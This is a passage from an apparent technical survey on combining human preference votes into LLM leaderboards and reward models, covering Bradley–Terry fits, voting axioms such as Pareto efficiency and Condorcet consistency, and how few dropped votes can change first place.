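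These majorities are based on very few votes. In four of the five pairs, the majority of English speakers disagreed with the majorities in the other three languages, but each of those three languages had only 5 to 30 votes on the pair. The finding that all three preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash to Claude Opus 4 is based on 32 votes in total. If judges in every language were evenly split, English would still be alone on one side an eighth of the time. Since 23 models form 253 pairs, a handful of such cases is weak evidence of real disagreement.

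*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* analyzes about 89,000 Arena votes in 116 languages. It reports that 72% of decisive votes cancel out against opposite votes on the same pair, and that Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, ranks last of 52 among speakers of Afro-Asiatic languages. The cancellation rate alone doesn't show whether groups disagree, because a 64 to 36 result cancels 72% of its votes whether the minority is a community with its own tastes or a random set of people who happened to get a poor answer.

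The paper's main result is that five rankings together "cover" over 96% of votes, while one global ranking covers 21%. A ranking covers a vote if it predicts the winner with enough confidence, and only one of the five has to do so. By that standard, a ranking with wide gaps between models and its exact reverse would together cover every decisive vote, even if judges had voted at random. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much the extra rankings explain. The paper also finds that scores spread out much more within languages than within random groups of votes, which is better evidence if the random groups were as small as the language groups.

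Rankings for individuals are even noisier. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking to each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users and found an average correlation of 0.043 with the global ranking. Each user probably cast too few votes to rank this many models. Their tastes are unlikely to be as unrelated as the correlation suggests, since Elo ratings for the same users diverged much less from the global ranking.

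The most reliable evidence comes from *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), which collected judgments of 28 models from 23,404 people recruited from known groups in the United States and Britain. The study fitted all groups together, so a group's ranking moves away from the overall one only as far as its votes justify. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55, and in Britain it fell from second to tenth. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being first overall. These groups disagree enough to change which models are in the top five, but far less than the split population in the six-model example.

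### Separate leaderboards

An alternative is to publish a separate leaderboard for each group. Someone who writes in Polish can then see which models other Polish speakers prefer, and readers don't have to work out why a model that most people dislike ranks third. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* favours a small set of rankings for this reason. It found that separate rankings by task alone fitted the votes hardly better than the global ranking did, while separating them by language improved the fit much more. A site should therefore check which divisions improve the fit before it publishes leaderboards for them.

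Each separate leaderboard has fewer votes. With 7% of the votes, a Chinese leaderboard would have confidence intervals almost four times as wide as those for the full data. A joint fit like the one Petrova and colleagues used reduces this problem, because a small group's scores stay close to the overall scores until there is good evidence that they differ.

Separate leaderboards also can't help groups that the site doesn't categorise. If the 60% and the 40% in the split population both write in English about the same subjects, every published category could show the same order, a to f. A locally stable list would still include f if judges answer enough comparisons to show that the people who dislike a also dislike b and c.

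No single ranking can serve both of these groups well, because whichever model comes first, at least 40% of judges rank it in the bottom half. A stable top three gives everyone a model they like, but a reader from the minority has to try three models to find it. If the site can tell the two groups apart, separate leaderboards would put each group's favourite first.

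## Learned scores for responses nobody compared

A leaderboard scores a fixed list of models using votes on all of them, while a *reward model* scores individual responses, including ones no judge has seen. To build a reward model, a developer shows people pairs of answers to the same prompt, records which they prefer, and fits a function that turns any prompt and answer into a number. A training algorithm then adjusts a language model so that its answers get higher scores (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*). The whole process is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

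A developer can also use the same function to evaluate finished models by scoring two models' answers to the same prompts and comparing the averages. A flaw in how the function combines judgments can therefore affect both what a model learns and how good it looks afterwards.

A reward model usually uses a language model to turn the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called *features*, and a simple final layer to turn the features into a score. Developers typically fit the reward model by maximum likelihood under Bradley–Terry, as on a leaderboard. A leaderboard has a separate strength for each model, so the fit can raise one without changing the others. But in a reward model, changing the weight on a feature changes the score of every response with that feature. These shared weights make it possible to score new responses, but they also break an axiom that Bradley–Terry satisfies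 on leaderboards.

### Scores that are linear in features

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case. Response $c$ has a list $\phi_c$ of $d$ features, and its score is a weighted sum of them:

$$r_\theta(c) = \theta \cdot \phi_c = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \theta_k\,\phi_{c,k}$$

Each judge ranks responses with the same kind of formula but their own weights. The rule must return a *feasible* ranking, meaning one that some choice of weights produces.

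Most rankings are infeasible when there are many more responses than features. Suppose a, b and c in the running example are responses, the only feature is length, and a is longer than c but shorter than b. A positive weight ranks the longest response first and a negative weight ranks the shortest first, so a always comes second. Whatever the votes, the learned scores can't produce the majority order a, b, c. Ge and colleagues therefore require pairwise majority consistency only when the majority order is feasible. Pareto efficiency needs no such exception, because each judge's own ranking is feasible and respects every unanimous preference.

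The restriction disappears when there are few responses. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that every ranking is feasible if there are at most $d+1$ responses and their features are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane and so on).

To fit the weights, one minimises a total penalty for contradicting the judges:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} n_{ij}\,\ell\big(r_\theta(j) - r_\theta(i)\big)$$

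Setting $\ell(x) = \log(1+e^x)$ gives Bradley–Terry. Ge and colleagues prove that a rule of this type violates both Pareto efficiency and pairwise majority consistency if $\ell$ takes values below $\ell(0)$ and is either strictly convex or both convex and nondecreasing. These conditions cover most losses used in practice, including the hinge and exponential losses.

### How a fit reverses a unanimous preference

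Their proof uses six responses with two features each. In the version below, two judges each weight the features 1 and 3, and a third judge weights them −1 and 0. The last column shows the Bradley–Terry scores when all three judges compare every pair.

| Response | Features | Score from each of two judges | Score from the third judge | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.93 |
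| x′ | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| y | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.51 |
| y′ | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| z′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| z | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

1. Start with x, y and z alone. Two judges rank them x, y, z and the third ranks them z, y, x, so every pair splits two to one. By symmetry, the best Bradley–Terry scores are evenly spaced, with y halfway between x and z.
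2. The first feature is already evenly spaced, at 2, 1 and 0. The best weights are therefore about 0.47 on the first feature and 0 on the second.
3. Now add a near-copy of each response. All three judges prefer z′ to z, two because they like its higher second feature and one because they like its lower first feature.
4. Fit again. Most of the new comparisons repeat the old ones, so the weights move only to about 0.42 and 0.09. Response z′ now scores below z.

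The fit contradicts all three judges on this pair. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, because two of the three judges share a complete ranking and the fit returns a different one.

If the first weight is positive, z′ scores above z only if the second weight is more than twice the first. The gap between y and z would then be more than three times the gap between x and y, although the judges split two to one on both pairs. Correcting this one comparison would therefore worsen the fit on many others.

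If the scores were unrestricted, we could swap the scores of z and z′ without changing any others. The proof of Pareto efficiency for leaderboards uses this swap, but no choice of weights can produce it here.

Ge and colleagues also stress that their method violates pairwise majority consistency even with equal numbers of comparisons, in contrast to the earlier result of Noothigattu and colleagues. But the running example has 110 votes on every pair and shows the same violation without any features. The loss of Pareto efficiency is the more important new result.

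Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that four responses are enough for a violation. They explain that when judges disagree, large weights increase the loss because they strongly contradict someone, so disagreement limits the size of the weights. Within that limit, common comparisons and comparisons between very different responses have the most influence. In the example, x and z are 2.24 apart in feature space, but z and z′, the only pair on which everyone agrees, are just 0.11 apart and therefore have little influence.

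With thousands of judges, unanimity is too rare for this problem to matter much. Hollender and Kraiczy think it is more realistic when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, an arrangement that Conitzer and colleagues also suggest. One answer can easily beat another on all three, and a reward model that violates Pareto efficiency could then favour an answer that is less helpful and more harmful.

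### Building a feasible ranking from majorities

One possible repair is to penalise the fit only when it contradicts a majority. Ge and colleagues show that this restores pairwise majority consistency, but also prove that no rule based only on majorities can satisfy Pareto efficiency when scores are linear. If no feasible ranking agrees with every majority, the rule has to reverse one, and it may reverse a unanimous one because its input doesn't distinguish unanimous majorities from others.

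Their own rule, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, uses both kinds of information:

1. Calculate each response's Copeland score, the number of other responses it beats by majority.
2. Consider only feasible rankings that respect every unanimous preference.
3. Give first place to the response with the highest Copeland score among those that can come first in such a ranking.
4. Keep that choice and fill second place in the same way, then third, and so on.

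In the six-response example, the Copeland order is x, x′, y, y′, z′, z. Two judges hold this ranking, so it is feasible and the rule returns it. The rule satisfies Pareto efficiency and pairwise majority consistency. If most judges rank a response first, the rule does too, and the winner still wins if a judge moves it up.

Other voting rules don't adapt as well. Restricting Kemeny's rule to feasible rankings preserves a form of reinforcement for rankings but loses Pareto efficiency, and requiring Pareto efficiency as well loses reinforcement.

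The Copeland-based rule would be hard to use on real preference data because it needs the majority preference on every pair and a list of all unanimous pairs, while judges compare only a few responses each. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these by sampling, or by fitting weights for each judge and filling in the missing comparisons. Even then, one careless judge can keep a pair from being unanimous.

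More fundamentally, a ranking of the judged responses doesn't determine the scores of new ones. In the example, weights of (1, 3) and (1, 10) both give the required ranking. For a new response with features (−1, 0.2), the first set gives a score of −0.4, below z, and the second gives 1, above z. Both sets satisfy the axioms, but the main purpose of a reward model is to score new responses.

### Allowing small departures from linearity

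Nasipuri and colleagues (October 2026) give each judged response an adjustment, or *slack*, $\varepsilon_c$:

$$r(c) = \theta \cdot \phi_c + \varepsilon_c$$

The method minimises the total slack $\sum_c |\varepsilon_c|$ needed to put the preferred response ahead by at least a margin $\eta$ on every unanimous or majority preference. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1. If majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops enough of them to break the cycle, but never a unanimous one. The adjusted scores satisfy Pareto efficiency, pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency on any data, even if no linear formula describes the judges. The method solves one linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, whereas the Copeland-based rule may need to solve a number of linear programs that grows with the square of the number of responses.

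But a new response has no slack, so a developer can score it only with the weights $\theta$, and the guarantees don't apply to the weights alone. Minimising slack can also produce weights that make more mistakes than necessary. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with four responses whose single feature equals −3, −2, −1 and 60. One judge ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3 from best to worst. Minimising slack leads to a negative weight, which reverses four of the six preferences, while a positive weight would reverse only two. Their second program therefore adds a penalty whenever the weights alone don't meet the margin on a pair.

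They tested both programs on data from the Habermas Machine, in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements about a policy question. Each trial used 500 questions and 768 features per statement. The table shows the percentage of preferences that the weights alone reversed:

| Method | Unanimous | Other majority | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24 | 22.71 | 17.51 |
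| Smallest slack | 0.65 | 1.91 | 1.59 |
| Slack with penalty | 0.44 | 1.72 | 1.39 |

These figures imply that about a quarter of the preferences were unanimous, so Pareto efficiency is a substantive condition even when only five people judge each answer. The programs were also faster, taking about 5 and 12 minutes compared with 50 for Bradley–Terry.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the percentages come from the same preferences that the programs used to choose the weights, and the second program is designed to reduce such reversals. With 768 weights for 2,000 statements, a method can also fit chance patterns in the data. A test on new questions would show whether the weights make a better reward model. The difference between the two programs is small compared with the variation between trials.

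### More flexible scores and more even data

A more flexible formula does not necessarily prevent these failures. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomials of any fixed degree can violate both axioms under Bradley–Terry. They also prove that neural networks with one hidden layer, a fixed width and bounded weights can violate Pareto efficiency.

Their counterexample for polynomials of degree $d$ has two features and $d(d+1)+2$ responses. They place all but one of the responses so that a linear score fits the votes as well as any scores could, and no other polynomial of that degree fits equally well. They put the last response very close to an existing one, in a direction that every judge likes but that lowers the linear score. The best-fitting polynomial barely changes, so it ranks the new response below its neighbour.

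The construction needs 4 responses for a linear score and 112 for a polynomial of degree 10. A more flexible formula can therefore handle any particular counterexample, but a larger counterexample will make that formula fail too. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the networks behind current language models. Their results don't show how often a large reward model would reverse a unanimous preference on ordinary data.

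Better features don't remove disagreement either. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the gap between a reward model's loss and the lowest possible loss into two parts. One comes from responses that the features don't distinguish, and the other from preferences that no single score can match. If three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next in two thirds of comparisons, the log-odds around the cycle add up to $3\log 2 \approx 2.08$, but score differences around a cycle always add up to zero. The running example has no majority cycle, but its log-odds around a cycle still add up to 2.30. Features that treated b and c as identical would hide this mismatch, but they would also give b and c the same score.

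In their experiments, the total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. If the final layer is unrestricted, adding a feature can't worsen the best possible fit, because the layer can give that feature zero weight. The higher losses with more features must therefore come from limits on the scores or from the fitting method, so they aren't a reason to avoid rich features in general.

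Changing the data works better in theory. Hollender and Kraiczy describe each comparison by the difference between the two responses' features. If these differences point in every direction equally often, all have the same length, and at least two judges have different tastes, then fitting linear scores satisfies Pareto efficiency. The result holds for a wide class of losses, including Bradley–Terry, and for every possible pair of responses, including pairs that nobody compared.

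This is because, with such even data, a judge's loss for fitted weights of a given size depends only on the angle between those weights and the judge's own, and a smaller angle means a lower loss. If the fitted weights go against a direction that all the judges like, turning them towards that direction can reduce their angle to every judge's weights at once. That lowers every judge's loss, so the original weights weren't the best fit.

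The lengths can also vary within a fixed limit, as long as they vary in the same way in every direction and for every judge. A counterexample from Hollender and Kraiczy shows that Pareto efficiency can fail if comparisons are longer in some directions than in others. A developer can equalise lengths by rescaling each difference before the fit. Spreading the directions evenly is harder, and may require reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones. The theorem also assumes a continuous spread of directions, and Hollender and Kraiczy haven't yet worked out how many comparisons are needed to approximate one closely enough.

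Pairwise majority consistency still fails under these conditions, but it probably isn't desirable here. If 51% of judges share one set of weights and 49% share another, the axiom requires the reward model to follow the first group completely. If 2% of the judges moved to the second group, the model would have to follow that group completely instead. A compromise between the two groups seems more sensible.

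### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often produce several answers that differ by only a few words, so reward data contain many near-duplicates. Procaccia and colleagues call their condition for such data, mentioned earlier, *robustness to approximate clones*. Formally, for any tolerance $\delta$, there must be a distance $\epsilon$ such that adding a response $x'$ within $\epsilon$ of an existing response $x$ satisfies

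$$|\hat r'(x) - \hat r'(x')| \le \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad |\hat r'(y) - \hat r(y)| \le \delta \ \text{ for every earlier response } y$$

Here $\hat r$ and $\hat r'$ are the fitted scores before and after the addition, and distance is measured between features. The assumption is that each judge values similar responses similarly.

Standard fitting fails this test because it ranks responses by average win rate, so two exact copies of b moved a into first place in the running example.

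Their remedy gives each response a weight $w$ equal to the share of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other judged response. The fit then multiplies the votes on each pair by the product of the two weights. Suppose the possible responses fill a square with sides of length 1, and judges have compared responses at three of its corners:

| Response | Weight before | Weight after adding (0.9, 1) |
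|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

Most of the near-duplicate's weight comes from the response at (1, 1), and the weights of the other two responses change little. The weighted fit ranks responses by a weighted average win rate, $\sum_y w(y)\,p(x \succ y)$, where $p(x \succ y)$ is the share of votes that $x$ wins against $y$. If b and its copies shared b's original weight, b would stay ahead of a.

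Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on answers to "Describe Paris". They used GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of judge with different preferences for food, art and romance. With standard fitting, descriptions about romance scored highest on the original data, but descriptions about art scored highest after near-duplicates were added. With the weighted fit, adding near-duplicates hardly changed the scores. The experiment used one prompt and simulated judges, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

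The weights depend on which responses count as possible. An odd answer can receive a large weight just because no others are near it, even if no model would normally write anything like it. The theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, but a real response may appear only once. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses first, but the result then depends on the groups.

### Which voting axioms still make sense

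Some axioms no longer make sense when the aim is to score new responses. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, votes on other pairs couldn't affect the order of two responses that nobody has compared, so the reward model couldn't learn which of them is better. Neutrality fails too, because exchanging the votes for two responses doesn't exchange their features. In the length example, response a stays in the middle however the judges vote.

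Dai and Fleisig add that rules against ties, and the requirement to elect a majority's favourite, have no clear counterpart when the output is a score for every possible response instead of a winner. Unanimity does have one. In their version, if every judge in the population values one response more than another by over some margin, the two scores must differ by more than that margin, even if nobody compared the responses. Hollender and Kraiczy's even data satisfy this condition with a margin of zero.

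Their version of Condorcet consistency changes the original idea much more, because it compares the judges' *average* valuations instead of counting a majority. Suppose two judges value a above b by 1 point each, and a third values b above a by 3 points. The average is higher for b, so the axiom requires a higher score for b, although a wins the vote by two to one. The axiom is therefore no substitute for the original if reward models are meant to follow majorities. Pairwise votes also don't record how strongly each judge prefers one response to the other.

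A reward model also scores answers to different prompts on one scale, although judges normally compare answers to the same prompt. With linear scores, any feature that both answers share cancels out, so the votes give no evidence about its weight. This doesn't matter when two models answer the same prompts, but average scores from different sets of prompts aren't comparable.

Conitzer and colleagues consider independence of clones especially relevant to chatbots, for the reason given above. They are less sure about anonymity, because a developer may have good reason to give experienced judges more weight.

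They also worry about dishonest feedback. If two people rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3, the third can lower the average from 5 to 4 by rating it 0. Using the median would prevent this. Dai and Fleisig think strategic voting is less pressing for reward models, because there are so many responses and no single winner. That is reasonable for one judge among thousands, but less so for a small panel or a coordinated group.

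Finally, a person may care about how an AI system behaves across many cases, for example that it doesn't harm one group disproportionately. Flanigan and Si (2026) prove in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that choices between two outputs in a single case can't reveal the strongest priorities of this kind. A developer who cares about these priorities has to ask people about them directly.

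## Axioms and the assumption of a true quality

The axioms so far treat judgments as preferences to be combined fairly. A statistician might instead treat them as measurements. If each model has one true quality, which judges perceive imperfectly, then the right score is the best estimate of that quality, and conditions designed for elections are irrelevant. On this view, objecting that Bradley–Terry violates Condorcet consistency is like rejecting an average of thermometer readings because most of the readings were below it.

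### Votes as noisy measurements

*Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) contrasts two views of voting. In the first, voters want different things, and voting is a way to seek a compromise. In the second, some candidates really are better than others, and votes are noisy evidence of which ones.

The second view goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. He assumed that a true ranking exists and that a voter judges any pair correctly with the same probability $p > \tfrac12$. Suppose $R$ is the true ranking and it contradicts $D(R)$ of the $N$ judgments. If the judgments are independent, their probability is

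$$p^{\,N-D(R)}(1-p)^{D(R)} = p^N\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{D(R)}$$

The fraction in brackets is below 1, so each additional judgment that a ranking contradicts makes the votes less probable. The most likely ranking is the one that contradicts the fewest judgments, which is Kemeny's ranking whatever the value of $p$. Condorcet solved the problem only for two and three candidates. Peyton Young found the general solution almost two centuries later, according to *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021).

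In the running example, the order a, b, c contradicts 98 judgments and b, a, c contradicts 120. If judges are right 60% of the time, the votes are $(0.6/0.4)^{22}$, or about 7,500, times as probable under the first order as under the second.

### The noise model decides the rule

The most likely ranking doesn't always start with the model most likely to be best. According to *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012), Young found that when votes are noisy enough, the Borda winner is the alternative most likely to be best.

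In the example, if all six rankings are equally likely beforehand, the chance that a is best depends on both rankings that start with a, which contradict 98 and 188 judgments. The two that start with b contradict 120 and 142. If judges are barely better than chance, b is more likely to be best, because its rankings contradict fewer judgments on average. Once judges are right more than about 50.3% of the time, a is more likely to be best, because the ranking that contradicts the fewest judgments starts with a and outweighs the others. Since 232 of the 330 judgments agree with that ranking (a, b, c), Condorcet's model clearly favours a.

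Yet Bradley–Terry, which also uses maximum likelihood, favours b because it assumes a different kind of noise. In Condorcet's model, a judge is as likely to confuse the best model with the worst as with the second best. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2012), in *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice*, criticise Condorcet's model for this and for allowing a single judge's preferences to form a cycle. They prefer *random utility models*, in which each judge perceives every alternative's quality with some error and ranks the alternatives by perceived quality. One distribution of errors gives Bradley–Terry, and normally distributed errors give Thurstone–Mosteller. On election data and people's rankings of sushi, they found that normal errors fitted better, except when data were scarce.

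A likelihood-ratio test on the 330 votes in the example rejects both Condorcet's model and Bradley–Terry at the 5% level. Giving each pair its own win probability raises the log-likelihood by 19.2 over Condorcet's model and by 16.8 over Bradley–Terry, where gains of about 3.0 and 1.9 would be enough for rejection. The two rejected models also give opposite answers about which of a and b is truly better.

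Maximum likelihood can't determine which rule to use, because applying it requires choosing a noise model first. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that every scoring rule is the maximum-likelihood rule for some noise model. Borda with three models, for example, is the maximum-likelihood rule if a judge ranks the best model first with probability 4/7, second with probability 2/7 and last with probability 1/7. If votes needn't be independent, any rule is a maximum-likelihood rule for some noise model.

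However, Conitzer and Sandholm show that when votes are independent, any maximum-likelihood rule for the best model must satisfy reinforcement. The likelihood of a merged dataset is the product of the likelihoods of its parts, so an answer that maximises the likelihood of both parts also maximises that of the whole. Condorcet-consistent rules that return winners violate reinforcement, so none of them can be such an estimator. This does not rule out Kemeny's rule as a maximum-likelihood estimator, because it estimates a ranking. Bradley–Terry estimates strengths, and if the same strengths fit two datasets best, they also fit the merged dataset best. It can still violate separability, because two datasets may agree on the order of a and b without agreeing on all the strengths.

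### When the conflicts disappear

If the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right and every pair has unlimited votes, its scores agree with every majority, and adding copies of a model doesn't change them. Borda, Copeland and Kemeny also all return the same order, so the statistician is right that most of the conflicts between axioms disappear in this case.

An even weaker assumption can be enough to rank models correctly. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) shows that if strong stochastic transitivity holds and all pairs are equally likely to be compared, a Bradley–Terry fit to unlimited votes finds the true order even if the logistic curve is wrong. The fit may get the order wrong if some pairs are compared more often than others.

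If strong stochastic transitivity fails, more votes may not make ranking methods agree. If every count in the running example were multiplied by a million, the win rates would be known almost perfectly, but Borda and Bradley–Terry would still put b first, and Copeland and Kemeny would still put a first. The only thing left to decide would be what "better" should mean. Judges with different tastes can easily produce such data. The 110 judges described earlier, who each hold one fixed ranking, produce exactly these win rates without making any errors.

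When there are few comparisons, the conflicts can return even if Bradley–Terry is true, because chance can create cycles and hide a Condorcet winner. Counting wins is often a good estimator in this case. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) studies ranking by the number of comparisons won, which it calls Copeland counting, although on balanced data it gives the Borda order. This method works without the Bradley–Terry assumption, whereas a more elaborate algorithm that relies on the assumption performed poorly when the data didn't fit it.

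### Which case a leaderboard is in

Tang, Wang and Jin tested Bradley–Terry on eight datasets, including chess, tennis and 1.49 million Chatbot Arena battles among 129 models. For most of the datasets, they fitted strengths to half the games, then added those strengths as extra predictors when fitting the other half. If Bradley–Terry is true, the extra predictors can help only by chance. This test did not reject Bradley–Terry on the Chatbot Arena data, but a second test with different predictors did, with a p-value of 0.001. That p-value is somewhat weaker evidence against Bradley–Terry because they tried the second test after the first did not reject it.

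The misfit hardly matters for prediction. Tang and colleagues had several methods predict each battle before learning from it, and measured their average log loss, where lower is better and a coin toss scores 0.693. On Chatbot Arena, Elo scored 0.6607, and estimating a separate win rate for each pair scored 0.6619. The pairwise method can represent any cycle, but it has 8,256 win rates to learn, and its poorer predictions while learning them offset the benefit of its greater realism.

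Scarce data can't be the whole explanation. The data for Hearthstone, a card game, covered 27 types of deck with about 180 games per pair, almost as many per pair as Chatbot Arena. For Hearthstone, the separate win rates predicted better than Elo (0.6853 against 0.6898, where lower is better). The comparison is rough, since Chatbot Arena's battles are spread unevenly across pairs, but it suggests that language models come closer than Hearthstone decks to having a single overall strength.

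A large site should expect to reject Bradley–Terry whether or not the misfit matters. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, prove that with $n$ models and $k$ comparisons per pair, the smallest average deviation a test can reliably detect is proportional to $1/\sqrt{nk}$. Ignoring the constant, that is about half a percentage point for 427 models and 100 votes per pair. They also show that a deviation of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, ten times as large here, can be enough for Bradley–Terry and Borda to give different rankings. (On balanced data, this requires a fitting method other than maximum likelihood.)

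A statistical model's good fit to the votes wouldn't prove that a true quality exists. If model a beats model b by 60% to 40%, every judge may favour a with probability 60%, 60% of judges may always favour a, or a may give the better answer to 60% of prompts. Asking judges to repeat a comparison would help to distinguish the first two cases, because two votes by the same judge would differ 48% of the time in the first case and never in the second. An Arena prompt usually yields only one comparison, so Arena votes can't be used for this test.

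Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* that assuming a ground truth may be fundamentally flawed where people legitimately disagree, as in AI alignment. The assumption is much easier to defend for a mathematics problem than for a poem, but most leaderboards pool votes on both.

### Which rules predict best

Comparing rules by how well they predict new votes avoids the question of true quality, but the measure of accuracy partly determines which rule does best. If accuracy is the share of votes whose winner a ranking gets right, Kemeny's ranking is by definition the best for a given set of votes. Log loss requires probabilities instead of a ranking, and fitting a Bradley–Terry model means finding the strengths that minimise it.

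Lanctot and colleagues (2023) compared ranking rules on Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation, using 31,049 online games among 52,958 people. They held out 3,000 games at random and ranked the players on the rest. For each held-out game, they counted how many of the 21 pairs of players the ranking put in the wrong order. Over 50 random splits, Copeland's rule had the lowest error, significantly lower than Elo's, while Borda's was significantly higher.

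This is weak evidence about leaderboards because the average person played about four games, whereas a model on Arena has thousands of votes. Borda's poor result may also come from adding up points instead of averaging them, which favours people who play often.

Copeland's advantage over Elo also disappeared in a later version of the experiment, reported in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025). In this version, every player in the held-out games had to appear in at least one training game. Copeland and Elo both put 8.34 pairs per game in the wrong order, compared with 10.5 for random guessing.

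The 2025 paper's own method, *Soft Condorcet Optimization*, gives each competitor a rating $\theta$ within a fixed range and minimises

$$\tilde L(\theta) = \sum_{i \neq j} n_{ij}\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta_j - \theta_i}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to a gap in ratings. When gaps are large compared with $\tau$, a vote costs almost 1 if the ratings contradict it and almost 0 if they agree with it, so the total is close to the count that Kemeny's rule minimises. Under Bradley–Terry, by contrast, the cost of a contradicted vote keeps growing with the gap.

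This cap on the cost is what protects a Condorcet winner. Since $\sigma(-x) = 1 - \sigma(x)$, the votes between a and any rival $x$ contribute

$$n_{xa} + (n_{ax} - n_{xa})\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta_x - \theta_a}{\tau}\right)$$

If a is the Condorcet winner, $(n_{ax} - n_{xa})$ is positive for every rival x, so raising a's rating always lowers the loss. Model a therefore has the highest rating allowed when the loss is at its minimum.

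Finding that minimum is harder, because gradient descent, which improves the ratings in small steps, can get stuck. On 12,680 sets of votes from PrefLib, a public archive, it ranked the Condorcet winner first in 92–100% of the cases that had such a winner and no more than 500 alternatives. With more than 500 alternatives, the figure fell to 56%.

On Diplomacy, this method put 8.10 pairs in the wrong order, and a variant with a different loss, Fenchel–Young, put 8.05. The variant ordered 61.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 60.3% for Elo. This small gain is slightly overstated, because 8.10 and 8.05 are the lowest errors on the held-out games before the error began to rise again. The variant doesn't always put a Condorcet winner first, so Condorcet consistency is probably not what improved the predictions.

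Lanctot and colleagues also simulated tournaments among 20 players with known skills. Their method came closest to the true ranking when at least 59% of pairs had never met, although Elo did about as well when the matchups were random.

Tests on language models have given conflicting results. On Chatbot Arena data, Daynauth and colleagues found F1 scores of 0.90 for Elo, 0.88 for Glicko (a relative of Elo that tracks how uncertain each rating is) and 0.82 for Bradley–Terry. Bradley–Terry's low score is puzzling, because its fit matches every model's total wins in the training votes and should come close on a random quarter of the data.

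Daynauth and colleagues advise against Elo despite its high score. Its results depended heavily on the step size $K$, and two runs that each averaged over 10,000 random orders of the votes still ranked a pair of models differently. They recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets. On Tang, Wang and Jin's data, which have six times as many votes, Elo and Glicko differed by only 0.0005 in log loss. Predictive accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer one of these methods, or to give up an axiom an evaluator cares about.

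### How few votes can change first place

A leaderboard can predict well overall even if first place depends on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model under Bradley–Terry. They estimated each vote's influence, removed the most influential votes and refitted Bradley–Terry. Refitting confirms that the removals they report change the top model, but smaller sets might also change it.

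| Dataset | Votes removed | Total votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, the two votes were losses by one version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing them moved it above another version of GPT-4. Such upsets have unusual influence because a Bradley–Terry fit makes each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Removing a loss lowers the model's predicted wins by the probability the fit gave it of winning that comparison, so its score has to rise to match its actual wins again. That probability is about 0.5 for a loss to an equally rated model and close to 1 for a loss to a much weaker one.

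The result mostly shows that the top two were almost tied, and a buyer would lose little by choosing either. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. MT-bench also has only six models, so close contests at the top are less likely. In the running example, removing 13 of b's wins over a is enough to put a first under Bradley–Terry. Copeland and Kemeny put b first only after 23 of a's wins over b are removed.

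No choice of axioms would prevent this sensitivity. If a beats b by 50,001 votes to 50,000, removing two of a's votes reverses the result under majority rule, the only rule that satisfies May's axioms. An alphabetical ranking is stable but useless, because it ignores the votes. Axioms describe how a rule responds to every possible dataset, while stability depends on how close the actual dataset is to one with a different result.

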